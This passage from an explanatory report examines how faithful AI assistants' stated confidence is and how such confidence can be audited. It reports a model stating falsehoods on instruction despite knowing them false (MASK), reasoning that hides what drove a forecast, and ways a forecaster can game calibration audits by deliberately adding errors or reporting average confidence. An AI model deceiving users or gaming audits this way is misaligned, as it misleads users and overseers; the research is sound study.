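Miao and Ungar also report that asking for an answer and a rating together worsens the match between confidence and accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it also had to solve the problem, they pointed in opposite directions, with a similarity as low as −0.63. The researchers suggest that reasoning interferes with the rating. But their prompt asked for the rating before the solution, so the written solution can't have influenced the number. The instruction to do both seems to have been enough to cause the effect. The effect may also be limited to small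 models, since DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 gave very accurate confidence ratings alongside their trivia answers.

The researchers also changed the stated number directly by adding to the model's activations, a technique called steering. On maths problems, this moved Mistral's average confidence from 65% to as low as 23% or as high as 99%. They then used the accuracy probe to set the amount of steering for each question, which reduced the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. A developer could apply this correction, but it isn't available to ordinary users.

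The reasons a model gives for its confidence may be no more reliable than the number. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the forecaster's prompt one at a time. In 23% of the cases where this changed the forecast a lot, the written reasoning stayed the same. When the researchers planted misleading evidence, the reasoning hid its influence less often, in 2.9% of cases. A larger version of the forecaster had mostly settled on its answer and its confidence before it wrote any reasoning. An assistant's explanation for being 80% sure may therefore leave out what produced that figure.

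### Hedging words, "I don't know" and ratings

If a model's words and numbers both reflected the same inner uncertainty, they should agree. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi tested this with short logic stories in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026). In one, a pencil is in a red, a white or a blue box, and the reader learns only that it isn't in the white one. A careful speaker would say that it might be in the blue box. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, 300 stories like this and 150 in which the evidence settled the question.

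The model expressed its certainty in three formats: completing a sentence, answering with "I don't know" as an option, and giving a rating from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain). When the evidence didn't settle the question, it wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of the sentence completions, 27% of the answers with the "I don't know" option, and 80% of the ratings.

The formats weren't quite equivalent. The abstention prompt told the model when to say "I don't know", while the rating prompt asked how confident it was about the answer without first asking for one. A 5 could therefore mean that the model was sure the pencil was in the blue box, or sure that nobody could tell. The model also rated its confidence on a five-point scale rather than as a percentage, and it answered without step-by-step reasoning. These results are a reason for caution about numbers from one small model, but Confidence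 Bench shows that larger ones can do much better.

Mazzaccara and colleagues then looked for patterns of internal activity that made the model hedge. Strengthening 20 of these patterns corrected 32 of 34 overconfident sentences and turned 30 of 82 wrongly confident answers into "I don't know", but changed only one of 241 overconfident ratings. Suppressing the same patterns stopped the model from hedging altogether, even in stories where it had hedged correctly.

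So in this model, the activity that produces "might" has almost no influence on the rating. One reason is that the model already gave "5" an average probability of 95% on the stories it got wrong, which left little room for other signals to change the rating. Someone who saw "it might be in the blue box" and a rating of 5 out of 5 could not tell which to believe.

### Training a model to hedge faithfully

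Developers can also train a model to match its wording to its uncertainty. Eikema and colleagues do this without telling the model which answers are right. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. For each answer, work out what share of the other answers don't contradict it.
3. Add a matching phrase, such as "likely" for 55–70% or "very likely" for 80–90%.
4. Train the model on the resulting sentences, so that it learns to hedge without needing ten attempts.

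For example, if six of the other nine replies to the tax question agreed with "31 January", the training sentence would be "It is likely that the return is due on 31 January."

For the largest model tested, OLMo2 13B, training raised the match between the model's wording and the agreement among its answers from 0.52 to 0.78 on questions about less well-known people and works. The trained model did almost as well on two other question sets. Accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 3.6 percentage points, depending on the questions and the version of the method. A numerical version scored slightly higher, at 0.81. It used an added component to predict the agreement from the model's activations, rather than writing percentages as text. It never gave more than 80% on the main test set, even though the model's answers sometimes agreed almost completely.

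The trained model's sentences could still confuse a lay user. The model answered only about 22% of the questions on the main set correctly, and its answers varied widely, so it called more than half of them "impossible" or "almost impossible". Asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, it replied that it was unlikely to be Bryan Elsley. He was the model's best guess, but the sentence reads as a reason to rule him out, much as "doubtful" makes people think about an event not happening. "Impossible" is also the wrong word for an answer that one in ten replies might support. The score rewards wording that matches the model's uncertainty, whether or not it helps the user.

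Eikema and colleagues are clear that their method leaves correctness to the model's earlier training, so a faithful model can still be confidently wrong.

### What an honest percentage could mean

None of these comparisons measures a model's belief directly. Token probabilities depend on the prompt, and agreement among answers depends on how much randomness the researchers allow and which answers they count as the same. A probe depends on the labels it was trained on and on which part of the model it reads. Gani and colleagues found that these measures can also give conflicting results for the same reasoning. If one measure supports a stated 80% and another doesn't, the measurements alone can't show which one reflects the model's belief.

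A model may not contain a single confidence number to report. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), activations just before the answer accounted for 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in a separate, calibrated measure. The study describes both as incomplete readings of a richer internal state. But that state distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59. When the model declined to answer, it seemed to rely on its confidence rather than on any extra information about whether it was right. These results suggest that a model does not always contain an accurate number it could report.

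A person is sincere when they say what they believe, but sincerity in a model has to be defined as something people can test. A stated percentage could count as sincere if it stays about the same when the question is reworded, if it matches another measure that the tester named in advance, or if it fits what the model does next. Kumaran found that stated ratings predicted whether a model would give or withhold its answer, which is evidence of sincerity in the last sense, even though the ratings were poor guides to correctness.

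Honesty could also mean that a model doesn't change its answer under pressure. Anthropic uses a test called MASK, which compares what a model says it believes with what it says when a user or the operator's instructions push it to contradict that belief. The stated "belief" is just another answer, given without pressure, but a contradiction between the two is still informative. Claude Mythos 5.1 did worse on MASK than other recent Claude models. It was more likely to write, on instruction, that the moon landing was faked, even though it had identified the claim as false in its reasoning. MASK covers statements, not percentages, but a similar test could ask for a confidence figure, then ask again with an instruction to reassure customers.

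A percentage can be honest by any of these definitions and still be inaccurate. If the tax authority moved the deadline after a model's training ended, "31 January, 95% sure" could match everything measurable about the model but be wrong. Accuracy doesn't guarantee honesty either. After steering, the numbers from Miao and Ungar's models were right more often because a probe trained on marked answers set them, so they are little evidence of what the models would otherwise have reported.

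A user deciding whether to check a date mainly needs the model's stated percentage to be accurate. Its honesty matters more for kinds of questions on which nobody has tested the model. A developer can correct a model's percentages using trivia questions, but the correction may not work for tax questions. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted to token scores under one prompt didn't carry over to another prompt, even though the questions and answers were the same.

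## What does it take to check stated confidence after the fact?

Testing assistants on trivia can't replace checking the confidence they state in everyday use. One in five answers given at "80% sure" should be wrong, so one wrong date at that confidence doesn't prove an assistant is miscalibrated. A single mistake refutes only a claim of 100% confidence. For this reason, Bickel and Kim advise weather forecasters never to give a 0% or 100% chance of rain (*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, 2008).

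Anything short of certainty has to be checked against a record of many statements. An audit of such a record has five steps:

1. Log each claim word for word, with the stated confidence, the model version and the time.
2. Before looking at any outcomes, write down the rule for settling each claim, which means deciding whether it was right.
3. Draw a random sample if there are too many claims to check.
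4. Have someone settle the sampled claims without seeing the confidence.
5. At each confidence level, compare the share of right answers with the level itself.

### Where ordinary chat gets in the way

Even a log entry that reads "31 January, 80% sure" is incomplete without the user's question and the tax year, because British taxpayers who file on paper have an earlier deadline. If a reply makes five claims and gives one percentage, the auditor has to decide which claims the percentage covers. The log also needs the model version, because developers keep updating their models. Meyer and colleagues limit their conclusions to the versions they recorded. They also published their prompts, marking decisions and a hash of the raw replies, a short code that would change if anyone edited the files.

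Writing a good rule for deciding whether a forecast came true takes work. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, turned statements from US intelligence reports into questions that somebody could settle. In their invented example, a warning that one armed group "might seek to confront" another becomes the question of whether there will be a "lethal confrontation" before 1 January 2014. They define that as at least 100 deaths within a week, with at least ten on each side, confirmed by a major news source. Two of their 105 real questions still proved impossible to settle.

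The rule for judging a claim has to be set before the outcome is known, because people can stretch a vague claim afterwards. "The deadline is around the end of January" could be counted as right whether the date was 28 January or 2 February.

A lot of what assistants write has no outcome to check. "You should probably hire an accountant" is advice, and sensible people could disagree about it even after the fact. Other claims can't be checked because users act on them. A user who reads "you'll probably be fined if you file tomorrow" may file today, so nobody learns whether filing tomorrow would have led to a fine. An auditor can exclude both kinds of statement but should report how many were excluded, since the results apply only to the rest.

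Reference answers can be wrong or disputed too. Meyer and colleagues dropped a trivia question about where French fries come from because the answer is contested. Human markers also make mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows how these distort a result. Suppose markers reject 5% of right answers and accept 10% of wrong ones, and an assistant's "90%" answers are right 90% of the time. The markers will accept 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 86.5% of them, and the assistant will look overconfident by 3.5 percentage points. Checking more answers doesn't remove this error, so somebody has to measure the markers' error rates and adjust for them.

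Outsiders can't draw a random sample of conversations because the conversations are private, and the reports that users volunteer are a poor substitute. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If users report 30% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, the auditor receives 60 wrong answers and 40 right ones, and a perfectly calibrated assistant appears to be right 40% of the time. The user-flagged errors that OpenAI uses to test new models can't show calibration either.

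Hiding the stated confidence from the person who judges each claim is the easiest step to get right. A judge who sees "95% sure" beside a doubtful answer may be more willing to mark it correct. But in chat, the confidence is often part of the sentence, so someone has to change "I'm fairly sure it's 31 January" to "the date is 31 January" before the judge reads it.

### How many answers are enough?

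Even a perfectly calibrated assistant won't get exactly 80 out of 100 right. The usual formula for the 95% margin, the range that chance alone will stay within 95% of the time, is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the stated confidence and *n* is the number of settled claims. For 100 claims at 80%, this is 1.96 × √(0.16 ÷ 100) = 0.078, or about 8 points either way.

| Settled claims at 80% | 95% margin |
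|---|---|
| 40 | 12.4 points |
| 100 | 7.8 points |
| 400 | 3.9 points |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points |

An auditor who checks 100 claims stated at 80% confidence would accept any result from 73 to 87 right answers. An assistant whose "80%" answers were right only 70% of the time would still pass about three times in ten. Halving that margin of error takes four times as many claims.

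These numbers apply to each confidence level separately. An auditor who wants a margin of about 2.5 points at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% needs several thousand settled claims, and several thousand more to check tax and medicine separately. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports that the forecasting company Hypermind accumulated 1,141 settled questions in 12 years. A popular assistant could produce that many claims quickly, but someone would still have to settle them.

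The formula is also unreliable for small samples, especially near 0 and 100%. Bickel and Kim ignored any percentage that forecasters had used fewer than 40 times. They based this on a rule of thumb that *n* × *p*(1 − *p*) should be above 10, which gives 40 at 50% confidence. The same rule requires 63 claims at 80% and 211 at 95%.

The claims must also be independent. When an assistant has learned a wrong date, it may give that date to everyone who asks. If 100 logged claims come from 20 questions, each asked by five users who all got the same answer, the auditor has 20 pieces of evidence and a margin of 17.5 points. In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) acknowledge a similar problem with rain forecasts. Their margins assume independence, and they write that the true margins would be wider.

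Small samples can also inflate the expected calibration error (ECE). ECE averages the size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, regardless of their direction, so chance gaps add up instead of cancelling out. If a perfectly calibrated assistant gives 20 answers at each of five confidence levels (55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%), its measured ECE will average about 0.07, although its true calibration error is zero. With 200 answers at each level, it will average about 0.02.

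Using more groups increases this bias, because each group is smaller. Using fewer can hide real errors, because overconfidence at one stated level can offset underconfidence at another in the same group. An auditor can allow for the bias by simulating a perfectly calibrated assistant that states the same confidence figures and checking whether the real one did worse. Meyer and colleagues sorted 99 answers into ten groups, so part of the small ECEs they reported is probably noise. The Brier score doesn't have this bias, because it scores each answer separately.

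### Can auditors get away with fewer human checks?

Human checking is slow, and in October 2026 Choi and colleagues tested a method meant to reduce it. The auditor groups the logged answers by stated confidence and checks a random few at each level. The auditor then estimates overall accuracy by averaging the accuracy at each level, weighted by the number of answers at that level. Suppose 80% of the answers came with high confidence and 20% with low confidence, and the auditor finds that 90% of the checked answers in the first group and 50% in the second are right. Overall accuracy is about 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%.

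This works even if the confidence figures are badly calibrated, because they are used only to sort the answers into groups. It can also find confident errors, which an auditor would miss by checking only the answers that the assistant was unsure about.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice exam questions, of which it got 80.54% right. They treated the results as unknown, drew a sample, estimated the accuracy from it, and repeated this 5,000 times. With 200 checks, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points when they divided the checks in proportion to the number of answers at each confidence level, and 4.56 points when they divided them equally. The equal split put too many checks on levels that GPT-5.5 rarely used.

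The proportional method is only modestly better than a plain random sample, which would have a typical error of about 2.8 points with 200 checks. A random sample would need roughly 250 checks to match the proportional method's 2.46 points, so sorting by confidence reduces the number of checks by about a fifth.

The method also estimates overall accuracy rather than calibration. If an assistant seldom states 60% confidence, a proportional sample will contain few such answers, and the auditor will learn little about whether they are right about 60% of the time. An auditor who cares about calibration therefore has reason to sample extra answers from the rarer confidence levels, and can still weight the results to estimate overall accuracy.

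Another way to save effort is to let a second language model mark the answers. The auditor then has to know how often this judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, and can correct for both:

accuracy = (share accepted − acceptance rate for wrong answers) ÷ (acceptance rate for right answers − acceptance rate for wrong answers)

When GPT-5.5 judged answers to a set of questions with images, it accepted 84.4% of the right answers and 40.2% of the wrong ones. If it accepted 70% of a model's answers, the model's accuracy, corrected for these errors, would be (0.700 − 0.402) ÷ (0.844 − 0.402), or about 67%. Dividing by 0.442 more than doubles any sampling error in the 70%. People also have to mark a batch of answers by hand to find the two acceptance rates.

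Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a judge with a model on the text questions. Only six could have required less human work than checking a random sample, even under favourable assumptions, and none could on the questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's text answers correctly 84% of the time, but GPT-5.5 was right on about 80.5% of those questions, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored almost as well. Using Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge would have taken about four times as many human checks as using no judge. All these tests used multiple-choice questions with known answers, and judging open conversation is likely to be harder.

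### Why words are harder to audit

If the assistant replies "probably 31 January", the auditor has no number to compare with the outcomes. If the assistant's maker has published a lexicon that assigns numbers to words like "probably", and the assistant follows it, the auditor can use the number listed there. The auditor can also ask readers what number they think the word implies.

Stastny and Lehner wanted to compare 41 intelligence reports with an internal prediction market, in which analysts across the US intelligence agencies trade points on future events and the price serves as a probability. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so Stastny and Lehner asked five experienced analysts who hadn't written them to read them and estimate the percentages they implied for 99 questions. Each question had between one and four readers.

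The readers' percentages differed by 50 points or more on 22 of the 83 questions that had at least two readers, so a score for those forecasts depends heavily on who read the report.

The inferred probabilities were also less accurate than the market, missing the outcome by an average of 41.6 points compared with the market's 30.2. Readers took the reports to give 24 events a probability of around 70%, but only a third of those events happened. Either the reports were badly overconfident or the readers had misunderstood them.

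Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, argued that the readers had largely reported their own opinions. They had given a personal forecast on each question before reading the report, and these forecasts correlated at 0.52 with the probabilities they then inferred from it. The personal forecasts were about as accurate as the market, with average Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.188 respectively, while the inferred probabilities were less accurate, at 0.252. Mandel thought that inferring a percentage from a whole report was so hard that the readers fell back on their own forecasts, and that trying to infer one mostly added noise.

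Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied that some correlation was inevitable, since both numbers were forecasts of the same events. Suppose someone guesses Toronto's temperature for each month and then copies a published forecast. The two lists will rise and fall together, though the guesses can't have influenced the copying. To isolate the influence of readers' own views, Lehner and Stastny compared each reader's personal forecasts with the probabilities that *other* readers had inferred. That correlation averaged 0.26, against 0.43 when both numbers came from the same reader. The difference between the squares of these correlations is about 0.12, so they estimated that readers' own views explained roughly 12% of the variation.

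The researchers also denied that the reports contained a correct number for readers to find, since an analyst who writes "fair chance" may mean nothing more exact than that. They had set out to score the reports as readers understood them.

The reply is a good answer to the charge that readers mostly copied their own opinions, although it rests on five people and some small overlaps between them. It doesn't help an auditor much, because if the score depends partly on the reader, the writer can blame any bad result on a misreading, and the 22 large disagreements make that excuse plausible. An assistant that states "80%" doesn't have this excuse. Mandel suggested that future studies either use the midpoints of an official lexicon or have some analysts give numbers from the start.

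Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, describes research by Barnes on Canadian analysts who were reluctant to use numbers. Because numbers are easy to test, the analysts worried that others would use them to evaluate their performance. They also found probabilities hard to calculate and feared giving a false sense of precision. The American analysts who spoke to Lehner and Stastny resisted numbers because, they said, readers mistake a percentage for the result of a formal statistical analysis.

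Expressing probabilities in words can make a large body of work almost impossible to score. Dhami cites a review of 379 declassified US intelligence estimates from 1964 to 1994 that found numerical probabilities in only 4% of them. In Dhami's own study, 26 British analysts used 145 different phrases to describe eleven probabilities from 0 to 100%, and they used "possible" for everything from 10% to 60%. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for "possible" without first settling what probability it means, so AI companies may also be tempted to express confidence in words.

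As a compromise, the assistant could log a number but show the user a word. Dhami notes that intelligence analysts who have to produce numbers typically leave them out of the final report, so this already happens elsewhere. Logging the number would make scoring possible, but the score would apply only to the hidden number. If the assistant logs 80% and the user takes "probably" to mean 60%, the assistant can get a perfect score in the audit while the user is misinformed.

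### How auditors check rain forecasts

American rain forecasts show that audits can work on a large scale. The National Weather Service, the government's forecaster, was already scoring its rain probabilities with a version of the Brier score when *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988) appeared. The agency now checks its forecasts routinely and has a standing instruction on how to do it, *Verification* (2022). According to a webinar by its parent body, NOAA (2026), recent checks help recalibrate the computer models that are combined into forecasts, although experts decide how much weight each model gets for rain probability.

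Outsiders can audit private weather forecasters because their forecasts are public. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997) compared about a year of official and media forecasts for Oklahoma City and found no clear best forecaster.

Bickel and Kim audited The Weather Channel's forecasts. The channel kept no archive of them, so Bickel and Kim wrote a program to copy the forecasts from its website at the same time every day for 14 months. They collected 169,163 forecasts for 42 places, from the same day to nine days ahead. They had started with 50 places but dropped eight because the nearest weather station was too far away or at a very different altitude. They counted a day as wet if the nearest station recorded at least 0.01 inches of rain during the 12 daytime hours that the forecast covered.

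The Weather Channel's same-day rain forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but its 20% forecasts were not. The channel forecast a 20% chance of rain 4,930 times, and it rained on 5.5% of those occasions. With so many forecasts, even the 99% margin that Bickel and Kim used is only about 1.5 points, so chance can't explain the gap.

The audit also pointed to a likely cause. The company's forecasters changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software adjusted the probability to match. The software counted anything below 30% as dry, and seems to have treated all dry forecasts as nearly the same. Forecasts for eight and nine days ahead, which people rarely edited, had a different fault. They were often 0% or 60% and hardly ever 50%, and they scored worse than quoting the average frequency of rain every day would have.

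The later, much larger study by Bickel and colleagues covered almost 13 million forecasts from three providers at 734 weather stations. The National Weather Service's website left a blank when the chance of rain was 0%, and usually when it was 10%, so the researchers had to decide what a blank meant. They counted it as 0%, reasoning that most users would read it that way.

An auditor must also decide how to count a reply such as "31 January" that shows no sign of doubt. Counting it as 100% confidence is harsh, because a single wrong answer would then prove the assistant miscalibrated. Leaving out such replies would let an assistant avoid the audit by never stating its confidence. The auditor could reasonably report the accuracy of unhedged answers separately.

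In a very large sample, even small gaps between stated and observed frequencies can count as miscalibration. With about 250,000 forecasts for each season and number of days ahead, the margins allowed for chance were so narrow that most of the percentages the National Weather Service used in the warm season failed the test. So an auditor should decide beforehand how big a gap would matter to users, as well as how big a gap could be due to chance.

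Rain forecasts are easy to audit for several reasons that don't apply to AI assistants. Rain gauges, which the forecaster doesn't control, record the outcome of each forecast within days. Everyone who looks up the same town sees the same forecast, so a researcher can record what the public saw. Two people who ask an assistant the same question, however, may get different answers and percentages.

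### Who could audit an assistant?

Developers are in the best position to audit their own assistants, because they have the conversations and know which model produced each reply. But they also have the most to lose from a bad result, and they choose which results to publish.

Outside researchers can collect the answers themselves, as Bickel and Kim did, by asking the assistant a fixed set of questions every week and logging the replies. They don't need the company's permission to see private data, and they can choose questions with clear answers. But their questions may be easier or tidier than those of real users, and a new account has none of the chat history that might change an answer. The assistant may therefore perform very differently for the public than it does in the test.

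An independent auditor with access to the company's records could combine the strengths of both. The auditor would need:

- a random sample of conversations that the auditor draws, with enough of the earlier messages to make each claim clear;
- the total number of statements at each confidence level, including replies with no stated confidence, so that the sample can be weighted correctly;
- the model version, the time, any hidden instructions from the company, and whether the assistant had searched the web;
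- exactly what appeared on the user's screen, including any label or colour that signalled confidence.

Privacy is the main obstacle. Deleting names may not be enough, because a question about an unusual illness or tax problem can identify the person who asked. The auditor could work on the company's computers and take away only the totals, or users could agree in advance to share their conversations. People who agree may differ from those who don't, so an audit of volunteers should report how their questions compare with everyone else's.

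Current law requires much less than this. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the system's instructions. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. An assistant that answers a question about a tax deadline wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

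In the United States, consumer protection law prohibits companies from advertising accuracy figures they can't support. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. Both sets of rules mainly cover the accuracy a company declares for its product as a whole, and neither explicitly requires an assistant's "80% sure" to be right 80% of the time.

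## How can misleading confidence pass an audit?

An auditor with a random sample, careful marking and full access to a company's records can still approve an assistant whose confidence misleads people. Calibration is an average over many answers, and an average can hide errors that follow a pattern. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant states 80% confidence in every answer and gets 80% of them right, but every wrong answer confuses minutes with hours.

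Suppose an assistant says it is "80% sure" of every answer, but gets every conversion between minutes and hours wrong and everything else right. If those conversions make up 20% of the questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, yet anyone who knew about the flaw could predict which answers would be wrong. Someone who asks it to convert 150 minutes into hours sees the same "80% sure" as someone who asks for the tax deadline, although only the second person will get a correct answer.

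### What recalibration can fix

Dey and colleagues split the average squared error (the Brier score, when answers are simply right or wrong) into three parts:

Brier score = outcome noise + hidden information + mapping error

- Outcome noise is the uncertainty that would remain even after using everything available about the question and the answer.
- Hidden information is the variation in how likely answers are to be right among answers with the same stated number.
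- Mapping error is the average squared gap between the stated number and the share of answers at that number that are right.

The table applies this to the example, to a version of it with 90% instead of 80%, and to an assistant whose mistakes nobody could predict.

| Assistant (80% of answers right) | Outcome noise | Hidden information | Mapping error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 90%, fails on all time conversions | 0 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
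| Says 80%, fails on all time conversions | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Says 80%, fails unpredictably | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

An auditor who sees only percentages and outcomes can't tell the last two assistants apart, but users could if someone warned them to check time conversions.

Recalibration replaces each stated number with a corrected one, such as 80% wherever the assistant would have said 90%. It can remove only the mapping error, and removing that error lowers the score in this example from 0.17 to 0.16. Reducing the hidden information requires another input, such as whether the question involves a time conversion.

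Real models' confidence scores leave out information in this way too. Dey and colleagues tested four small open models on yes-or-no questions. A predictor that used the models' internal activity as well as their original scores had a Brier score 0.012 to 0.017 lower than the same predictor reduced to a correction of the original scores.

A better Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In one test on maths problems, a rule accepted answers with a confidence score of 0.9 or higher and sent the rest for review. Recalibration lowered one model's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, just below the threshold, so the share of answers accepted fell from 73% to zero.

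### Testing for leftover patterns

Dey and colleagues look for patterns that recalibration leaves behind by subtracting the stated confidence from each outcome. In the example, the difference is −0.8 for every time conversion and +0.2 for every other answer, and the differences average zero.

The auditor multiplies the remainders for pairs of answers and averages the products, giving more weight to pairs of similar answers. If the errors follow no pattern, the average is about zero. Suppose the auditor gives pairs of the same type a weight of 1 and mixed pairs a weight of 0. The product is 0.64 for two conversions and 0.04 for two other answers, so the average over all pairs is 0.2² × 0.64 + 0.8² × 0.04 = 0.051. If every pair counted equally, the average would be exactly zero, because the mixed pairs, at −0.16 each, would cancel the rest.

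The two answers in a pair must come from different questions, because answers to the same question often share a mistake. That shared mistake could look like a wider pattern.

The auditor also has to decide which answers to group together. Grouping by subject might miss a pattern of errors in time conversions, because these are scattered across cooking, travel and medicine. A test that finds no pattern therefore doesn't show that the remaining errors are small.

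### Calibration within groups

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out even within one topic. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, built a predictor of whether a small model's answers were right and corrected it topic by topic. On computer security questions, the predictor looked well calibrated for answers it rated 70–80% likely to be right. Its average confidence in them was 76.1%, and 74.7% were right. But when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest.

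These figures imply only 34 answers in the weaker group and 53 in the stronger one. The gap is too large to explain by chance, but the researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it may not be typical. Across four sets of questions, correcting for features of the reasoning as well as the topic lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0%.

Multicalibration is calibration within every group on a chosen list, where groups may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a standard of fairness. A lender could predict that everyone in a poor community has the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but they would hurt residents who were more likely than average to repay.

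Someone must be able to identify the groups from the data before knowing the outcomes. Demanding calibration among "the answers that turned out to be wrong", for example, would make no sense. The list also can't include every conceivable group, because calibration within all of them would require almost perfect predictions.

An audit can group an assistant's users by language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to include a phrase showing how sure it was. The answers it worded most confidently were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin, so an audit in English alone would have been too favourable. Bilingual participants were also more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English equivalent. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites earlier studies that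 found worse calibration outside English, especially in languages with little training data.

### How many groups can an auditor afford?

Each group needs enough settled claims of its own. The auditor also has to allow for chance, because with 200 groups and the usual 95% margins, a perfectly calibrated assistant would fail in about ten of them. The table shows roughly how many claims made with 80% confidence an auditor needs for a margin of 8 points in every group, while keeping the chance of even one false alarm at 5%. It assumes the groups don't overlap.

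| Groups | Claims per group | Total claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 240 | 4,800 |
| 200 | 350 | 70,000 |
| 2,000 | 460 | 920,000 |

Twenty topics in ten languages already make 200 groups. If groups overlap, one claim can count towards several of them, so the total number of claims needed rises more slowly. *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (Shabat, Cohen and Mansour, 2020) proved that the size of a single random sample then needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of the claims. If one group supplies 1% of the claims, for example, an auditor who needs 350 from it has to draw about 35,000. Sampling extra claims from small groups avoids most of that work.

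Building a predictor that is calibrated in many groups can take more data than checking whether an existing predictor is. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), halving the error takes about eight times as much data if the number of groups grows as the error target gets stricter, compared with four times for ordinary calibration.

### Passing without any knowledge

A forecaster can also pass a calibration test without knowing anything about the subject. Foster and Vohra proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) by treating forecasting as a game. In the game, a forecaster with no weather data gives a chance of rain every day, while an opponent chooses the weather to make the forecasts look miscalibrated.

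If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent wins by choosing a dry day whenever the rule gives a 50% or higher chance of rain, and a wet day otherwise. The forecaster can remove this advantage by choosing the forecast partly at random, so that the opponent no longer knows what it will be.

Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, explain why randomising is enough. If the opponent had to reveal each day's odds of rain in advance, the forecaster could round them to the nearest 10% and be close to calibrated in the long run. The minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, implies that committing first is no disadvantage in a game like this, where both sides can randomise. So some randomised forecasting method must keep the calibration error small against every opponent, even one who reveals nothing.

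The proof assumes that:

- the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast;
- forecasts come from a fixed list, such as multiples of 10%;
- the sequence is long;
- the opponent can react to earlier forecasts but can't foresee the next random choice.

The theorem shows that a long, well-calibrated record isn't enough to prove knowledge. It doesn't describe how today's assistants arrive at their confidence numbers, because an assistant seldom learns whether its last answer was right.

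*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) describes how a forecaster can cancel past errors by deliberately making new ones. If 85% of its "80%" answers have been right so far, it can attach 80% to a few answers it expects to be wrong. Choosing at random which claims count makes this harder, because the forecaster can't tell which errors need cancelling.

An adviser can also pass an audit by reporting its average confidence instead of its confidence in each answer. For example, it could label every answer "80%" when it knows that half have a 95% chance of being right and the other half have a 65% chance.

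### Tests that are harder to fool

The ECE can penalize honest forecasts. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities of events are spread evenly between one-third and two-thirds. A forecaster who states each probability exactly almost never repeats a number, so each forecast forms its own group and the measured ECE is at least 0.33. A forecaster who says 50% every time gets an ECE close to zero.

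Their alternative splits the forecasts into two groups at a cut-off, squares the total error in each group, and averages the result over all possible cut-offs. A forecaster gets the best expected score by forecasting honestly. However, always saying 50% would score almost as well in this example, so the measure still gives little credit for distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

Foster and Hart conclude in *Calibeating* that tests of expertise should use the Brier score, because a forecaster can always make the calibration error small. The Brier score also rewards forecasts that separate likely events from unlikely ones, which the calibration error does not.

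A Brier score alone can't show whether a forecaster has used all the available information, because the auditor doesn't know how much of the score comes from randomness in the outcomes. Foster and Vohra similarly recommend scoring rules in general for comparing forecasters, but not for validating one in isolation.

Other pass-or-fail tests have the same weakness as calibration. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni considered tests that end after a fixed number of forecasts and nearly always pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. He proved that someone who knows only the test can nearly always pass it too. Keeping the test secret doesn't help if the forecaster knows which tests are possible, because a random choice among tests of this kind is itself a test of this kind.

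Later researchers found tests that resist this by changing one of Sandroni's assumptions:

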